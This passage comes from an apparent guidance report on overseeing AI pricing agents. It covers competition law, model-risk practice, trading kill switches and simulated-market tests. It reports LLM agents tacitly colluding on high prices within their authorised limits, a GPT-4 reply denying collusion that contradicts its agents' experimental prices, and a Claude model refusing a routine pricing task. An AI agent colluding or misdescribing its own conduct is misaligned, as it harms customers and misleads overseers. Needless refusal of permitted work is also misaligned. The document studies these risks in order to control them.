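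The CMA wants advertised prices to be accurate and honest. They should include all unavoidable charges, and any reduction should be genuine. The retailer could be in trouble if its agent raised the kettle to $60 on Monday so that it could advertise $50 as a sale price on Tuesday. Charging $50 every day and displaying that price clearly would not conflict with this guidance. The CMA deals with collusion between pricing agents in separate work under competition law.

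The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes voluntary technical standards for companies, began a programme on agents in February 2026. It covers how agents work with other systems, how they prove their identity and how to secure them, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026). Pillsbury's *NIST AI Agent Standards* describes a separate NIST concept paper on identity and authorisation, as well as planned sessions to hear from financial services, health care and education.

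This work could help suppliers verify that a buying agent is authorized to place an order. Suppose a supplier receives an order for 5,000 kettles at $20 each from an agent claiming to act for the retailer. A common standard could let the supplier check that the agent belongs to the retailer and may spend $100,000. It would not help anyone judge whether $20 was a competitive price.

### When agents from different companies meet

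Most of this guidance assumes that a business can fix a problem by changing its own agent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a business no longer can. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, published the framework in August 2026 with funding from the country's industry department. The framework makes no policy recommendations and does not commit the government to anything.

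The framework sorts deployments by how much governance the interacting agents share. Under "singular governance", one organisation controls all the agents and can change or stop any of them. Under "federated governance", several organisations put agents into a shared environment with agreed rules, but each controls only its own. In "open environments", agents interact on public infrastructure with no central authority.

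The retailer could be in all these positions at once. It controls its pricing agent and its purchasing agent, so it can stop them from working against each other. If it sells through an online marketplace, the marketplace may set rules for every seller's agents. On the open web, its agent and the rival's agent read each other's prices, with no shared rules except the law.

For each risk, Reid and colleagues identify who can act, and they find that the controls become harder for a single company to apply as its agents deal with more outsiders. This is probably right for many failures. For example, if a stranger's agent floods the retailer's website with false orders, the retailer can block that agent but cannot repair it.

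High prices are a partial exception. The retailer can't control the rival's agent, but it takes both sellers to keep the kettle at $50, so either can end the arrangement by cutting its price. The retailer has no financial reason to do so, because it would earn less once the rival cut its price too.

Shared rules are also riskier here, although they are the usual answer when no company can solve a problem alone. Banks can meet to agree how their agents should identify themselves. But if two kettle sellers met to agree how their agents should respond to each other's prices, they might create an agreement that antitrust law prohibits, even if they meant to keep prices down. A marketplace or a public authority would be in a better position to write such rules.

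### The three sets of expectations side by side

The table compares the American and British advice on pricing software, the American guidance on bank models, and the guidance and law on agents. The first two columns draw on the sources in the previous two sections.

| | Antitrust compliance | Bank model risk | Guidance and law on agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to know | Whose data the software uses, and what the tool does | The model's purpose, assumptions, data and limits | What the agent can reach and do, and whether anyone can undo it |
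| What to test | Data inputs and, in Britain, responses to different instructions | Soundness of design, and predictions against results | Task accuracy, obedience to policy, use of tools |
| What to monitor | Price changes, contact with rivals | Performance, changes in customers or markets | Unauthorised or unusual actions, errors, complaints |
| What to record | Risk assessments, training, dealings with competitors | A list of models, validation findings, changes to vendor products | Actions, approvals and failures; logs for six months under the AI Act |
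| Who does it | Compliance staff, with managers' support | Reviewers able to challenge the builders | Managers, product and security teams, trained overseers |
| Legal force | Advice, backed by binding antitrust law | Advice, backed by powers over unsafe banking | Voluntary in Singapore; advice on binding consumer law in Britain; binding for listed uses in the EU from December 2027 |
| Harm in view | Customers overpay because rivals coordinate | The bank loses money | Wrong, unfair or unauthorised acts; in the EU, harm to health, safety or fundamental rights |

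Under all three sets of expectations, a business should know where it uses AI systems, make specific people responsible for them, keep checking them after launch and record what it finds. None of the three requires a business to read a model's internal computations in order to use the model. A retailer could therefore run one programme for all three and inventory each agent only once.

The expectations differ more on how long to keep records. Six months of logs may be enough to investigate a wrongly declined loan, but competition cases can take years. The Lithuanian travel agencies received the message about discounts in August 2009, and the EU Court of Justice ruled on it in January 2016. A retailer that deleted its agent's logs after six months could meet the AI Act's minimum, if the Act applied, and still lack the logs it needed to answer a competition authority.

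The larger differences come from the harm each set of expectations is meant to prevent. Bank examiners and customers both want accurate models, so accuracy checks serve both. But a retailer loses nothing when a customer overpays for a kettle, so a check designed to protect the retailer need not look for overpricing.

### An accurate, authorised and uncompetitive price

Suppose the retailer's agent and the rival's have both charged $50 for the kettle for 13 weeks. The competitive benchmark is still $40. The retailer asks three people to review its agent.

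A validator using the banks' methods compares the agent's sales forecasts with actual sales. The agent forecast 30 kettles a week, or 390 in total, and the shop sold 386. Weekly profit has risen 12.5%, from $800 before the agent took over to $900. The validator reports that the agent predicts demand well and meets its business objective.

A member of the product team follows the guidance for agents and checks whether the agent stayed within its authority. Every price was within the permitted range of $35 to $55. The agent used only approved tools, opened no forbidden files and left a complete log.

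The compliance officer looks for a rival's confidential data, messages between the agents and any instruction to fix prices, and finds none of them.

All three have done their jobs properly, but the two shops' customers are still paying $10 more than the benchmark price.

The validator missed the problem because the test covered only the prices that the agent charged. The validator could have asked for a forecast at $42.50, with the rival still at $50. An accurate forecast would be 45 kettles, for a profit of $1,012.50, so the agent is passing up $112.50 a week, at least in the short run.

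An agent might charge $50 because it has misjudged demand, as the simple software that ignored its rival did. A good validation result makes that explanation less likely, because it shows that the agent's forecasts are accurate. The agent may instead expect the rival to match a price cut, or it may be limited by something else, such as low stock. The validator's report can't show which explanation is right, but it gives the compliance officer a good reason to ask. However, none of the three sets of expectations clearly requires the compliance officer to read the report.

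The product team's check fails for a simpler reason. It tests whether an action was authorised, and the retailer authorised the agent to set prices. This test works well for a payment to a stranger or an attempt to open the payroll files, because those are different kinds of action from the ones the agent is supposed to take. Setting a price of $50 is the same kind of action as setting one of $40, and the agent has permission for both, so the check can't distinguish the wrong price from the right one.

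Monitoring for unusual behaviour could even favour the high price. After 13 weeks at $50, an alert based on past prices would flag a cut to $42.50 but not another week at $50. If the retailer changed the agent's instructions and both shops returned to $40, the retailer's weekly profit would fall by 11%, and a profit alert that allowed a 10% fall would flag this as a decline in the agent's performance.

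American bank supervisors and IMDA don't deserve all the blame for this. The supervisors wrote SR 26-2 to protect banks, and IMDA at least warned that pricing agents could settle on high prices. A business can also add competition to either kind of check. The validator could treat a large missed profit as a finding that needs an explanation, and the product team could write a pricing rule into the agent's permissions and test whether the agent obeys it.

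Writing that rule is difficult, though. A ban on prices above $40 requires the retailer to know the benchmark, which it can only estimate in a real market. A ban on raising prices in the expectation that a rival will follow requires the retailer to know why the agent chose a price. A rule about inputs, such as not letting the agent see the rival's price history, would be easier for the retailer, but it would also make the agent slower to notice when the rival had started a sale.

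Rules can cover more than a company's own losses, as they do in lending. A credit model could predict defaults accurately and still treat some applicants unfairly, for example by relying on a postcode that closely tracks ethnicity. IMDA lists unfair actions among the risks of agents, and the AI Act classes credit scoring as high-risk because it can affect people's rights. Lawmakers have not classed the pricing of kettles as high-risk, so the retailer has to decide for itself whether to check for unfair treatment, and checking may cost it $100 a week on a single product.

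## What to find out from the developer before deployment

The three reviewers in that example examined only the retailer's own records. Before signing a contract, the retailer could also have asked how the model behaves against competing agents and whether the rival uses the same model. It may have to ask both the vendor and the model's developer, because many vendors build their agents on another company's model and may know little more about it than the retailer does.

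| What to ask | Why the retailer needs to know | What it can do without an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which version of the model runs the agent, and how much notice comes before a change? | A new version may price differently, so earlier tests may no longer apply | Repeat a fixed set of tests every week |
| Has anyone tested the agent on pricing or buying? | General ability reveals little about how an agent competes | Run its own tests |
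| What failures have testers and customers found? | Staff can watch for them | Search for public reports of incidents |
| What data does the agent use when it sets a price, and who trains on the retailer's data? | A rival's confidential data could influence the price, or the retailer's data could reach a rival | Withhold sensitive data or choose another supplier |
| Which logs may the retailer keep? | It may have to explain a price years later | Save every query and reply itself |
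| Do competing sellers use the same model or vendor? | Their prices may move together | Assume that they do |

The developer's answer about testing needs follow-up questions, because "excellent results on business tasks" could mean only that the agent writes good invoices. The retailer should ask how many sellers the test market had, what instructions the agents received, and how far the agents' prices were from the competitive benchmark. "We have never tested that" is also a useful answer, because the retailer then knows that it must run the test itself.

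### How much developers publish

The index by Staufer and colleagues covers 30 agents available at the end of 2025. The developers of 25 agents had published no internal safety test results, and the index found no information about outside testing for 23. The gaps were largest for enterprise agents, which automate business tasks and are the kind a retailer would probably buy. They lacked public information in 66% of the safety fields, compared with 44% for chat products.

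Enterprise vendors tend to treat safety as a matter of data security and compliance certificates. HubSpot, for example, had a security firm try to break into its Breeze agents, but Staufer and colleagues found no description of the methods or results. Even a perfect result would not show how well the agents handle prices.

Access to records varied as well. Ten of the 30 agents showed customers a detailed trace of actions and reasoning, and six showed only a summary of the reasoning. Twelve offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the customer reached a usage limit. A retailer can check these features itself during a free trial.

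Developers have some good reasons to publish little. A detailed list of failures could help attackers and competitors. These reasons are weaker when a customer asks in confidence, so the retailer should ask even if the vendor's website doesn't cover the subject.

### What a system card tells a retailer

A system card is a developer's report on a system's tests and known risks. OpenAI's card for ChatGPT Agent is one of the few that cover an agent rather than only its underlying model. According to Staufer and colleagues, OpenAI evaluated whether the agent obeyed its usage policies, resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass its safeguards), invented facts and treated people fairly. OpenAI also evaluated the agent's autonomy, its ability to carry out cyberattacks, and the risk that it would help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

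The results on invented facts are relevant to the retailer because an agent might make up a rival's price. The jailbreak results matter if customers can write to the agent. The weapons tests matter a great deal to the public but have no bearing on how the agent would price kettles. None of these categories covers pricing against a rival, so the retailer couldn't learn from the card whether two copies of the agent would settle at $50.

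This is understandable, because OpenAI sells the agent for thousands of jobs and cannot test them all. But pricing is a common job with a well-known test. In an experiment described below, one academic collected 176,000 pricing decisions from four developers' models. A developer could easily do the same and publish the results.

### How well banks understand the AI they buy

Banks have more bargaining power than a kettle retailer and far more experience with models, but they also struggle to understand what they buy. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) surveyed firms for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (Bank of England, 2026). Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports that 24% of respondents claimed deep knowledge of AI systems from outside suppliers, compared with 77% for systems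 they had built. Most firms (81%) relied on the vendor's assurances and on contracts.

Outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms rated most important, up from 35% in 2024. Applying model risk management to vendors' models was difficult for 54% of respondents.

Only about 100 firms completed the whole questionnaire, and they assessed themselves, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report. Each firm also decided for itself what "deep knowledge" meant. Firms that overrate their knowledge probably do so for both kinds of system, so the gap between 24% and 77% is more informative than either figure alone.

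### When rivals ask the same model

Almost all the agents in the index run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. The retailer and its rival could therefore buy agents from different vendors and still get their prices from the same model.

Cao and Hu (2026), in *LLM Collusion*, work out mathematically when this would raise prices. In their model, two sellers follow one shared AI model's recommendations to set a high or low price in each round. Their profits depend on a number r, between 1 and 2, that measures how attractive the high price is. If r is 1.5, each seller earns 3 when both prices are high and 2 when both are low. When the prices differ, the cheaper seller earns 3.5 and the other 1.5. Each seller would therefore earn more in that round by choosing the low price, whatever the other did.

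In each round, the AI model has a hidden leaning towards high or low prices, which is the same for both sellers. Its propensity is the chance that it leans high, and its output fidelity is the chance that a recommendation matches the leaning. The developer periodically retrains the model on both sellers' prices and profits. If high recommendations have earned more on average than low ones, the propensity rises.

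This comparison is misleading when fidelity is high. A seller told to charge the high price usually has a rival who was told the same, so it earns 3, while a seller told to charge the low price usually earns 2. Either seller could have earned 3.5 by undercutting a rival who charged the high price, but the data contain few rounds in which anyone did, so high prices look better.

Cao and Hu prove that the long-run result depends on whether fidelity is above a threshold:

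threshold = ½ × (1 + √((2 − r) / r))

For r = 1.5, the fidelity threshold is about 0.79. Below it, retraining always drives the propensity to zero. Above it, the result depends on the model's initial propensity. If fidelity is 0.9, a model that starts below about 8% ends up favoring the low price. If it starts higher, its propensity settles at about 92%, and both sellers charge the high price in roughly three rounds out of four. These results assume the developer retrains on large batches of data. With smaller batches, chance can push the model to either outcome.

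A careful retailer may turn down the randomness in the model's output to make its tests repeatable, but this can make the problem worse by raising fidelity.

How far the result applies to real shops depends partly on whether the model favors the same choice for both sellers at the same moment. Real shops send separate queries, with their own instructions, costs and sales records, so a shared model may respond to them differently.

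The other assumption is that somebody retrains the model on both sellers' results. Cao and Hu point out that Google's Gemini and Anthropic use customers' conversations for training by default, but the Anthropic policy they cite is in its consumer terms. *ai value chain* (2026), a company blog post, finds that contract terms contradict the claim that developers secretly train shared models on business customers' data. So the developer probably doesn't retrain its model on the results of a retailer with a business contract. But a pricing vendor might pool its clients' results to improve its own agent, so the retailer should ask the vendor too.

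Prices can also match without any retraining. In *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), agents built on four developers' models competed in simulated markets with four sellers. The competitive benchmark was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. The agents couldn't communicate, and they had no price history in the first round. Gemini agents still opened at exactly 3.00 and Claude agents at exactly 2.50 in all 220 cases for each model.

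Lee then measured how far average profits had moved from the competitive level towards the monopoly level by the end of 200 rounds. They had moved 79% of the way in markets with four Claude agents and 72% in those with four Gemini agents, but only 24% in those with four DeepSeek agents. GPT agents earned less than the competitive profit on average, mostly because they priced so high that customers stopped buying. Sellers that use the same model can also all make the same mistake, which helps nobody. In four of the 20 all-Gemini markets, prices settled at 3.00, the agents' opening price, and each seller earned less than half the competitive profit.

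Choosing a different model from its rival's may not reduce the retailer's risk of collusion. Cao and Hu (2026) conclude in a revised version of *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture* that using different providers pushes the market towards competition, but Lee's results are less encouraging. Mixed markets averaged 31% and single-model markets 40%, a difference that could easily be chance. Markets with two Gemini and two Claude agents reached 92%, higher than in markets using either model alone. Only the markets with one agent from each developer, which averaged 2%, were less collusive than the average single-model market by more than chance would easily explain, and that evidence weakens after correcting for the number of comparisons. Using a bigger or smaller model than the rival may not help either. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, the larger model set the high price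 and the smaller one followed.

Cao and Hu's sellers price alike because they receive the same advice, while Lee's agents also watch and respond to each other, and they can do this whatever models they run on. A rival's use of another vendor is therefore weak evidence that prices are competitive. Lee used each developer's cheapest model with its reasoning set to the minimum, and stronger models may behave differently. The large differences between models are another reason to ask for notice of changes, because a new version could change the retailer's prices even if nobody changes the instructions.

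### Asking about rivals without inviting trouble

Shops that use AI to decide who gets a discount have another reason to care about shared models. If a shop's model wrongly predicts that a bargain hunter will pay full price, she may still get a discount from a rival. But if the rival uses the same model, it may make the same mistake and not offer her one either.

*Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (Jo, Creel and colleagues, 2025) proves that when two competing firms follow their algorithms' predictions to set personalized prices, customers are worse off the more the firms' errors coincide. The firms, however, may gain. Suppose a full-price sale earns twice as much as a discounted one, and three-quarters of customers would pay full price. If fewer than a third of these customers buy from the full-price firm when only the other offers them a discount, both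 firms earn more by making the same errors. A firm may even prefer a less accurate model because it matches its competitor's.

Jo and colleagues suggest that courts could treat such a choice as evidence of collusion, and could do the same when a company announces its choice of model as an invitation to others. The retailer should therefore not ask its rival which model it uses. It can ask the vendor whether it serves competing sellers, gives them the same settings and keeps their data apart. The retailer should also write down why it chose the model, and the rival's use of it should not be among the reasons.

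### What a contract can secure

The most valuable contract term for a pricing agent is probably notice of model changes, with the right to keep the old version while the retailer tests the new one. If the developer changes the model without notice, a retailer that tests weekly could let the new version make as many as 140,000 pricing decisions before testing it.

A contract can also let the retailer access logs and keep them for years. The retailer's own software can save what it sends and receives, but only the supplier can provide a hidden system prompt or the parts of a reasoning trace that it normally withholds. Audit rights would let the retailer, or an auditor both sides trust, inspect the vendor's test records and check that one client's confidential sales figures don't affect another client's prices. The certificates that Greystar must collect from its software vendors serve a similar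 purpose.

If the developer doesn't know why the agent chose $50, no contract can get the retailer an explanation, and an audit might not find one either. Similarly, a vendor that promises its agent "will not collude" may have no way to check that this is true. The vendor can pay compensation if the promise turns out to be false, but that would not remove the retailer's own liability. The vendor should refuse to disclose how a rival has configured its agent, because passing on that information could itself break competition law.

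A large bank can negotiate these terms and tell the vendor that its supervisor will ask about them. In Britain, the Treasury has also designated Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as critical suppliers to the financial system, so financial regulators oversee them directly. But Wraight notes that banks remain responsible for their own checks on suppliers. The oversight concerns resilience, so it may make outages less likely, but banks won't learn from it how an agent makes decisions.

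A small shop usually has to accept a supplier's standard terms, so its main power is in choosing the supplier. Nine of the 30 agents in the index let customers choose among models from different developers, which makes it easier to switch away from a model that sets strange prices. The shop can also prefer a supplier that names the exact model version and shows full traces. If a supplier won't name the model, the shop can't look up published experiments on it or easily tell when it has changed. Letting that agent suggest prices would be safer than letting it set them.

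## Setting limits and stop controls

A retailer that gets poor answers from the agent's supplier can still limit the agent's actions. It doesn't need to know why the agent priced a kettle at $2 if the program that applies the agent's prices rejects anything below $35. Such a limit also works against mistakes that nobody predicted, because it applies to the action regardless of its cause.

Financial trading is the best precedent for limiting AI agents. Trading firms' software sends orders far faster than anyone can check them, and regulators in the United States and Europe have long required firms to put limits on it.

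### What the trading rules require

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010. It applies to brokers and dealers that can send orders straight to an exchange, for themselves or for customers. The Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires controls reasonably designed to reject orders that would take the firm or a customer over a preset credit or capital limit, orders outside set limits on price or size, and apparent duplicates. The firm must control these limits itself and review the whole system at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

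The EU's rules, known as RTS 6, are more detailed. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires an investment firm that trades by algorithm to do the following:

- **Before release:** test the algorithm away from live trading, get approval from a person whom senior management has designated, and set limits on what it may trade, where and how much.
- **On every order:** block unusual prices, values and volumes, and switch off a strategy that has repeated itself a set number of times until a designated person turns it back on.
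- **During trading:** have both the trader and an independent risk team watch in real time, with alerts within five seconds.
- **In an emergency:** cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately, which the regulation calls "kill functionality".
- **Every year:** assess its own systems, write a validation report, and check that the systems can handle twice the highest volume of the previous six months.

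The firm must also record every material change to its software, including who made it and who approved it.

A firm can do nearly all of this without explaining why its algorithm placed a particular order. RTS 6 requires only that compliance staff have "at least a general understanding" of how the algorithms operate. ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, goes further in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), which interprets that phrase to mean that algorithms "should be explainable" and that firms are responsible for explaining how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. The briefing isn't binding, and ESMA accepts that some firms already use neural networks and generative AI to decide when to trade. It asks those firms to consider the risks when they set their limits, which they can do even if they can't explain the AI's decisions.

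### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares, had many controls but still lost more than $460 million because of a 45-minute software error. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes what went wrong. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The router still contained code called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and didn't retest Power Peg. If anything switched Power Peg on after that, it would keep sending orders indefinitely.

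In late July 2012 Knight began replacing Power Peg with new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The new code reused the yes-or-no setting that had once activated Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to the router's servers but missed one of the eight. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened at 9:30, orders with the reused setting reached the eighth server and activated Power Peg. While processing 212 customer orders, the router sent millions of orders and made more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold short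 (sold without owning) another $3.15 billion of shares.

Senior staff saw a huge position building but couldn't quickly tell where it came from. Knight had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technology team tried to repair the router while it was still trading. In one attempt, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those too.

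The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in the first case under the market access rule. The penalty was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost.

The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the release could have prevented the event. Acting on the emails could have prevented it too. But each of these fixes addresses only one mistake, and the next failure would probably have had a different cause. Knight had already responded too narrowly to a failure in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but didn't ask whether its other systems could send bad orders.

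An automatic limit on Knight's total position would have stopped the trading whatever the cause. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but nothing blocked new orders when Knight exceeded it. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second. A stop at $2 million might have caused false alarms, since the account also held other positions. But even a $100 million limit would have ended the trading in under a minute.

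Knight had a price limit that blocked orders more than 9.5% away from the market price. It didn't apply to these 212 orders because they arrived before the market opened. It wouldn't have helped much anyway, since an order at a normal price passes a price check even if it is one of millions sent by mistake.

### What supervisors have found since

Trading firms now seem to manage the basic limits well. The *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), by Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, examined ten firms that trade with their own money and found that all of them had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market. The firms also released new algorithms slowly and in phases.

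The weaknesses were mostly in how people managed the controls. In some firms it was unclear who was responsible for the limits, or compliance staff didn't understand how the limits worked. Firms that used vendors' algorithms relied on the vendors' simulation tests, and some had a poor understanding of how those algorithms were developed. According to the FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), two firms had to give attestations (formal assurances) that they would make progress. The review covered trading algorithms in general, so it is better evidence of how firms manage their limits than of how well limits work on AI agents.

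FINRA, which regulates American brokers, suggests that firms monitor what an agent can access, define when people must be involved, log its actions and restrict its behaviour, according to Mayer Brown (2025). The CFTC, which oversees American futures markets, was at an earlier stage. EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026) reports that it scheduled a public session for 28 October 2026 on whether and how its rules apply to trades by autonomous agents.

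Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden said in June 2026 that relying on a person to approve every agent action was "unlikely to be realistic" (Seers, 2026). She said the Bank was considering kill switches that could stop trading across a market. She also warned that agents might all respond to the same trigger in similar ways and make a crisis worse, according to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*. One firm's stop switch would do little to stop this, because each agent could be acting within its own firm's limits.

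### Limits for the retailer's agents

The retailer should start with a written mandate, which can be a single page. The mandate should list the products the agent may price, the information it may use, the limits on its actions, and the people who may change those limits. The program that applies prices should enforce the limits, and the agent should not have permission to edit that program. The table gives possible settings for the pricing agent and the agent that buys stock.

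| Limit | Example | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Price band | $35 to $55 for the kettle | The program rejects the price |
| Approval threshold | More than 5% from the morning's price | A person must approve the change |
| Daily change | More than 10% from the morning's price | The program rejects the price |
| Whole shop | Average price moves by more than 2% in a day | The agent pauses |
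| Repeats | More than four changes to one product in a day | The agent stops pricing that product until a named person restarts it |
| Spending | $10,000 an order and $30,000 a day | The order waits for approval |

The limits should apply to the agent's combined actions as well as to each one. If the 5% threshold applied to each change instead of the day's total, four changes could raise the kettle's price from $40 to $48.62 by evening without approval. ESMA asks trading firms for a similar check on large orders that software splits into small ones. The limit on the whole shop covers small rises spread across thousands of products.

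The spending limit should include orders that suppliers haven't confirmed yet. Knight's limits for its trading groups didn't count outstanding orders, while RTS 6 requires firms to count an order as soon as they send it. If the retailer counted only confirmed orders, its purchasing agent could place ten orders of $10,000 before the first confirmation arrived.

Limits on price changes should be the same for rises and falls, as the RealPage settlement requires for rents. An agent that can raise a price by 10% a day but cut it by only 2% would need five days to undo one day's rise.

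The right approval threshold depends partly on how many reviewers the retailer has. If 1% of the agent's 20,000 daily decisions need approval and each takes a minute, a reviewer will spend three hours and 20 minutes a day checking 200 decisions. At 5%, the retailer needs about two full-time reviewers.

ESMA distinguishes soft blocks, which a trader can override after a warning, from hard blocks, which a trader cannot override even with someone else's consent. The retailer's approval threshold is a soft block and the $55 ceiling is a hard one. Hard blocks still need exceptions, because a manager may want to clear the last 40 kettles at $18. Under RTS 6, an exception must be temporary and for a specific trade, and the risk team must check it before a designated person authorises it. The retailer could simplify this by having the head of pricing approve a clearance price for one weekend.

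Limits also go out of date. If the kettle's cost rises to $38, the $35 floor lets the agent sell at a loss. ESMA expects firms to review their limits periodically and to count how often each one is triggered. A limit the agent never reaches may be too loose, and one it reaches every day is probably too tight.

The retailer should release the agent in stages, as Singapore's guidance recommends. With 50 products, the agent makes 200 decisions a day, few enough for one person to read them all. But a first month without problems is weak evidence that the agent will work under unusual conditions. Knight also released its code in stages, over several days, and the fault appeared only when the new type of order arrived on 1 August. So the retailer's trial period should include a sale, a stock shortage and a price cut by a rival.

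A stop switch is harder to design for a shop than for a trading firm. A trading firm can cancel its unexecuted orders, but when a shop turns off its pricing agent, the agent's last prices stay on the website. If the shop stopped the agent because one of those prices was wrong, the wrong price remains in effect. It would be safer to return to the last price list a person approved, provided someone has checked it against current costs. Stopping a purchasing agent also doesn't cancel the contracts it has already made.

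The retailer should be able to stop the agent by removing its access to the website, without asking the vendor. ESMA expects trading firms to have the same ability. The mandate should say who may use the switch and when, so that staff don't spend 45 minutes looking for the cause first. A sensible rule would let anyone on the pricing team stop the agent but only the head of pricing restart it.

### High prices inside the limits

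None of these limits would prevent the agent from charging $50 for the kettle. That price is inside the band, and the agent could raise the price from $40 to $50 in five days, by up to 5% a day, without anyone's approval. If the retailer allowed rises of only 2% a week, the same increase would take 12 weeks. Staff would have more time to notice the slower rise, but they would need to check the price itself as well as the size of each change.

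RTS 6 requires automated surveillance for market manipulation in addition to order limits, because a manipulative order can have an ordinary price and size. Some firms in the FCA's review considered misconduct more thoroughly in surveillance after trading than in testing before release. Collusion would also be hard to catch with order limits. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, has warned that autonomous trading agents could collude.

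The retailer could lower its ceiling to $45. If the rival matched that price, customers would pay $5 less than at $50, but each shop would still earn $875 a week, compared with $800 at the competitive benchmark of $40. The shops would also find $45 easier to sustain than $50, because undercutting would be less profitable. By charging $41.25, a shop could gain at most about $28 in the first week, compared with $112.50 when both prices are $50. Its weekly loss after both prices fell to $40 would shrink by less, from $100 to $75.

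A $40 ceiling would solve the problem only while the benchmark stayed at $40. If both shops' costs rose from $20 to $26 a kettle, the benchmark would rise to $44, and the ceiling would force the retailer to charge less than a competitive price. The retailer could adjust the ceiling for costs, which it knows, but would still have to estimate demand.

A price ceiling that several sellers share can make matters worse, because it gives sellers who can't talk to each other an obvious price to settle on. If a vendor gives every kettle seller the same default ceiling of $50, two agents might each raise their price to $50, see the other at the same price, and stay there. This could happen even if neither agent was trying to collude, for example if both had overestimated demand and would have gone higher without the ceiling.

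The retailer should therefore set its own ceiling from its own costs and estimates, and keep it confidential. It may also help to leave the ceiling out of the agent's instructions and enforce it only in the program that applies prices, although the agent could still work it out from the prices the program rejects.

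## Testing the agent before deployment

The retailer's $55 ceiling allows a price of $50, so the retailer needs to find out before launch whether the agent would settle on that price. It can't learn this by asking the agent, because the reply may not match how the agent sets prices. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 in October 2024 whether it would lead a seller to collude, the reply was "No, I won't help you collude with other sellers", even though agents built on GPT-4 had already priced well above the competitive level in their experiments.

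A simulated market is a better test because the retailer decides how the simulated customers behave, so it can calculate the competitive price instead of estimating it. Real customers also don't pay any bad prices the agent sets during the test.

### Setting up a simulated market

Most researchers use a two-seller market that the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues used in 2020 to show that simpler self-learning programs can collude. In each round both sellers set a price, then see what they sold and earned. Customers buy according to a logit demand formula, which economists often use when people choose between similar products. Seller 1's sales are:

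q₁ = 100 × e^((a − p₁)/μ) / (e^((a − p₁)/μ) + e^((a − p₂)/μ) + e^(a₀/μ))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two prices, a is the quality of the products, a₀ is the appeal of buying nothing, and μ measures how different the products seem to customers. The standard settings are a = 2, a₀ = 0 and μ = 0.25, and each unit costs its seller $1. With 100 customers, the sales figures are also percentages of the market.

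A seller that takes its rival's price as given maximizes its profit by setting its markup over cost to μ divided by the share of customers who do not buy from it. In the competitive benchmark, both sellers do this, and each charges about $1.473, sells to 47% of customers and earns $22.30 a round. A monopolist that owned both products would not mind customers switching between them, so its best markup is μ divided by the share of customers who buy neither. It would charge about $1.925 and earn $33.75 a round on each product.

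Researchers summarise a run with a profit index:

index = (profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

An index of 0 means the agents earned the competitive profit, 1 means they earned the monopoly profit, and a negative index means they earned less than the competitive profit. In February 2026 Fish and colleagues tested agents built on GPT-5.2, which earned $27.19 on average. With their rounded benchmarks of $22.29 for the competitive profit and $33.75 for the monopoly profit, the index is (27.19 − 22.29) / (33.75 − 22.29), or about 0.43.

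The retailer should look at both the index and the price, because they can give different impressions. The GPT-5.2 agents charged $1.79 on average, about 70% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. If both had charged $1.79 in every round, each would have earned about $32.50, for an index of 0.89. They earned less because their prices varied. In the kettle market, a steady price of $45 is halfway between $40 and $50 but gives an index of 0.75.

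Neither number shows why prices are high. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* also tested whether bidders punished a rival that undercut them and whether high bids survived when the bidders became short-sighted. In two low-demand markets, the evidence pointed to tacit collusion, but some of the markup remained with short-sighted bidders, so market structure also contributed. The retailer can run similar checks by forcing the simulated rival to charge $42.50 for one round, or by telling both agents to maximize only this week's profit.

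The business should also replace the test's standard settings with its own costs and demand estimates. Because those estimates may be wrong, it should repeat the test with several plausible versions of demand.

### Two harmless-looking instructions

Fish and colleagues first checked whether each model could price competently without a competitor. GPT-4 found the monopoly price in all three of its runs, and the other four models never did. Claude 2.1 refused to continue in two of its three runs, in one case on the grounds that its advice might manipulate prices. When GPT-4 could keep notes to itself between rounds, it found the monopoly price in all 12 runs, but when the researchers erased the notes after every round, it succeeded in only six. A retailer could start with the same check, because testing an agent against competitors is of little use if it cannot price a product even without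 them.

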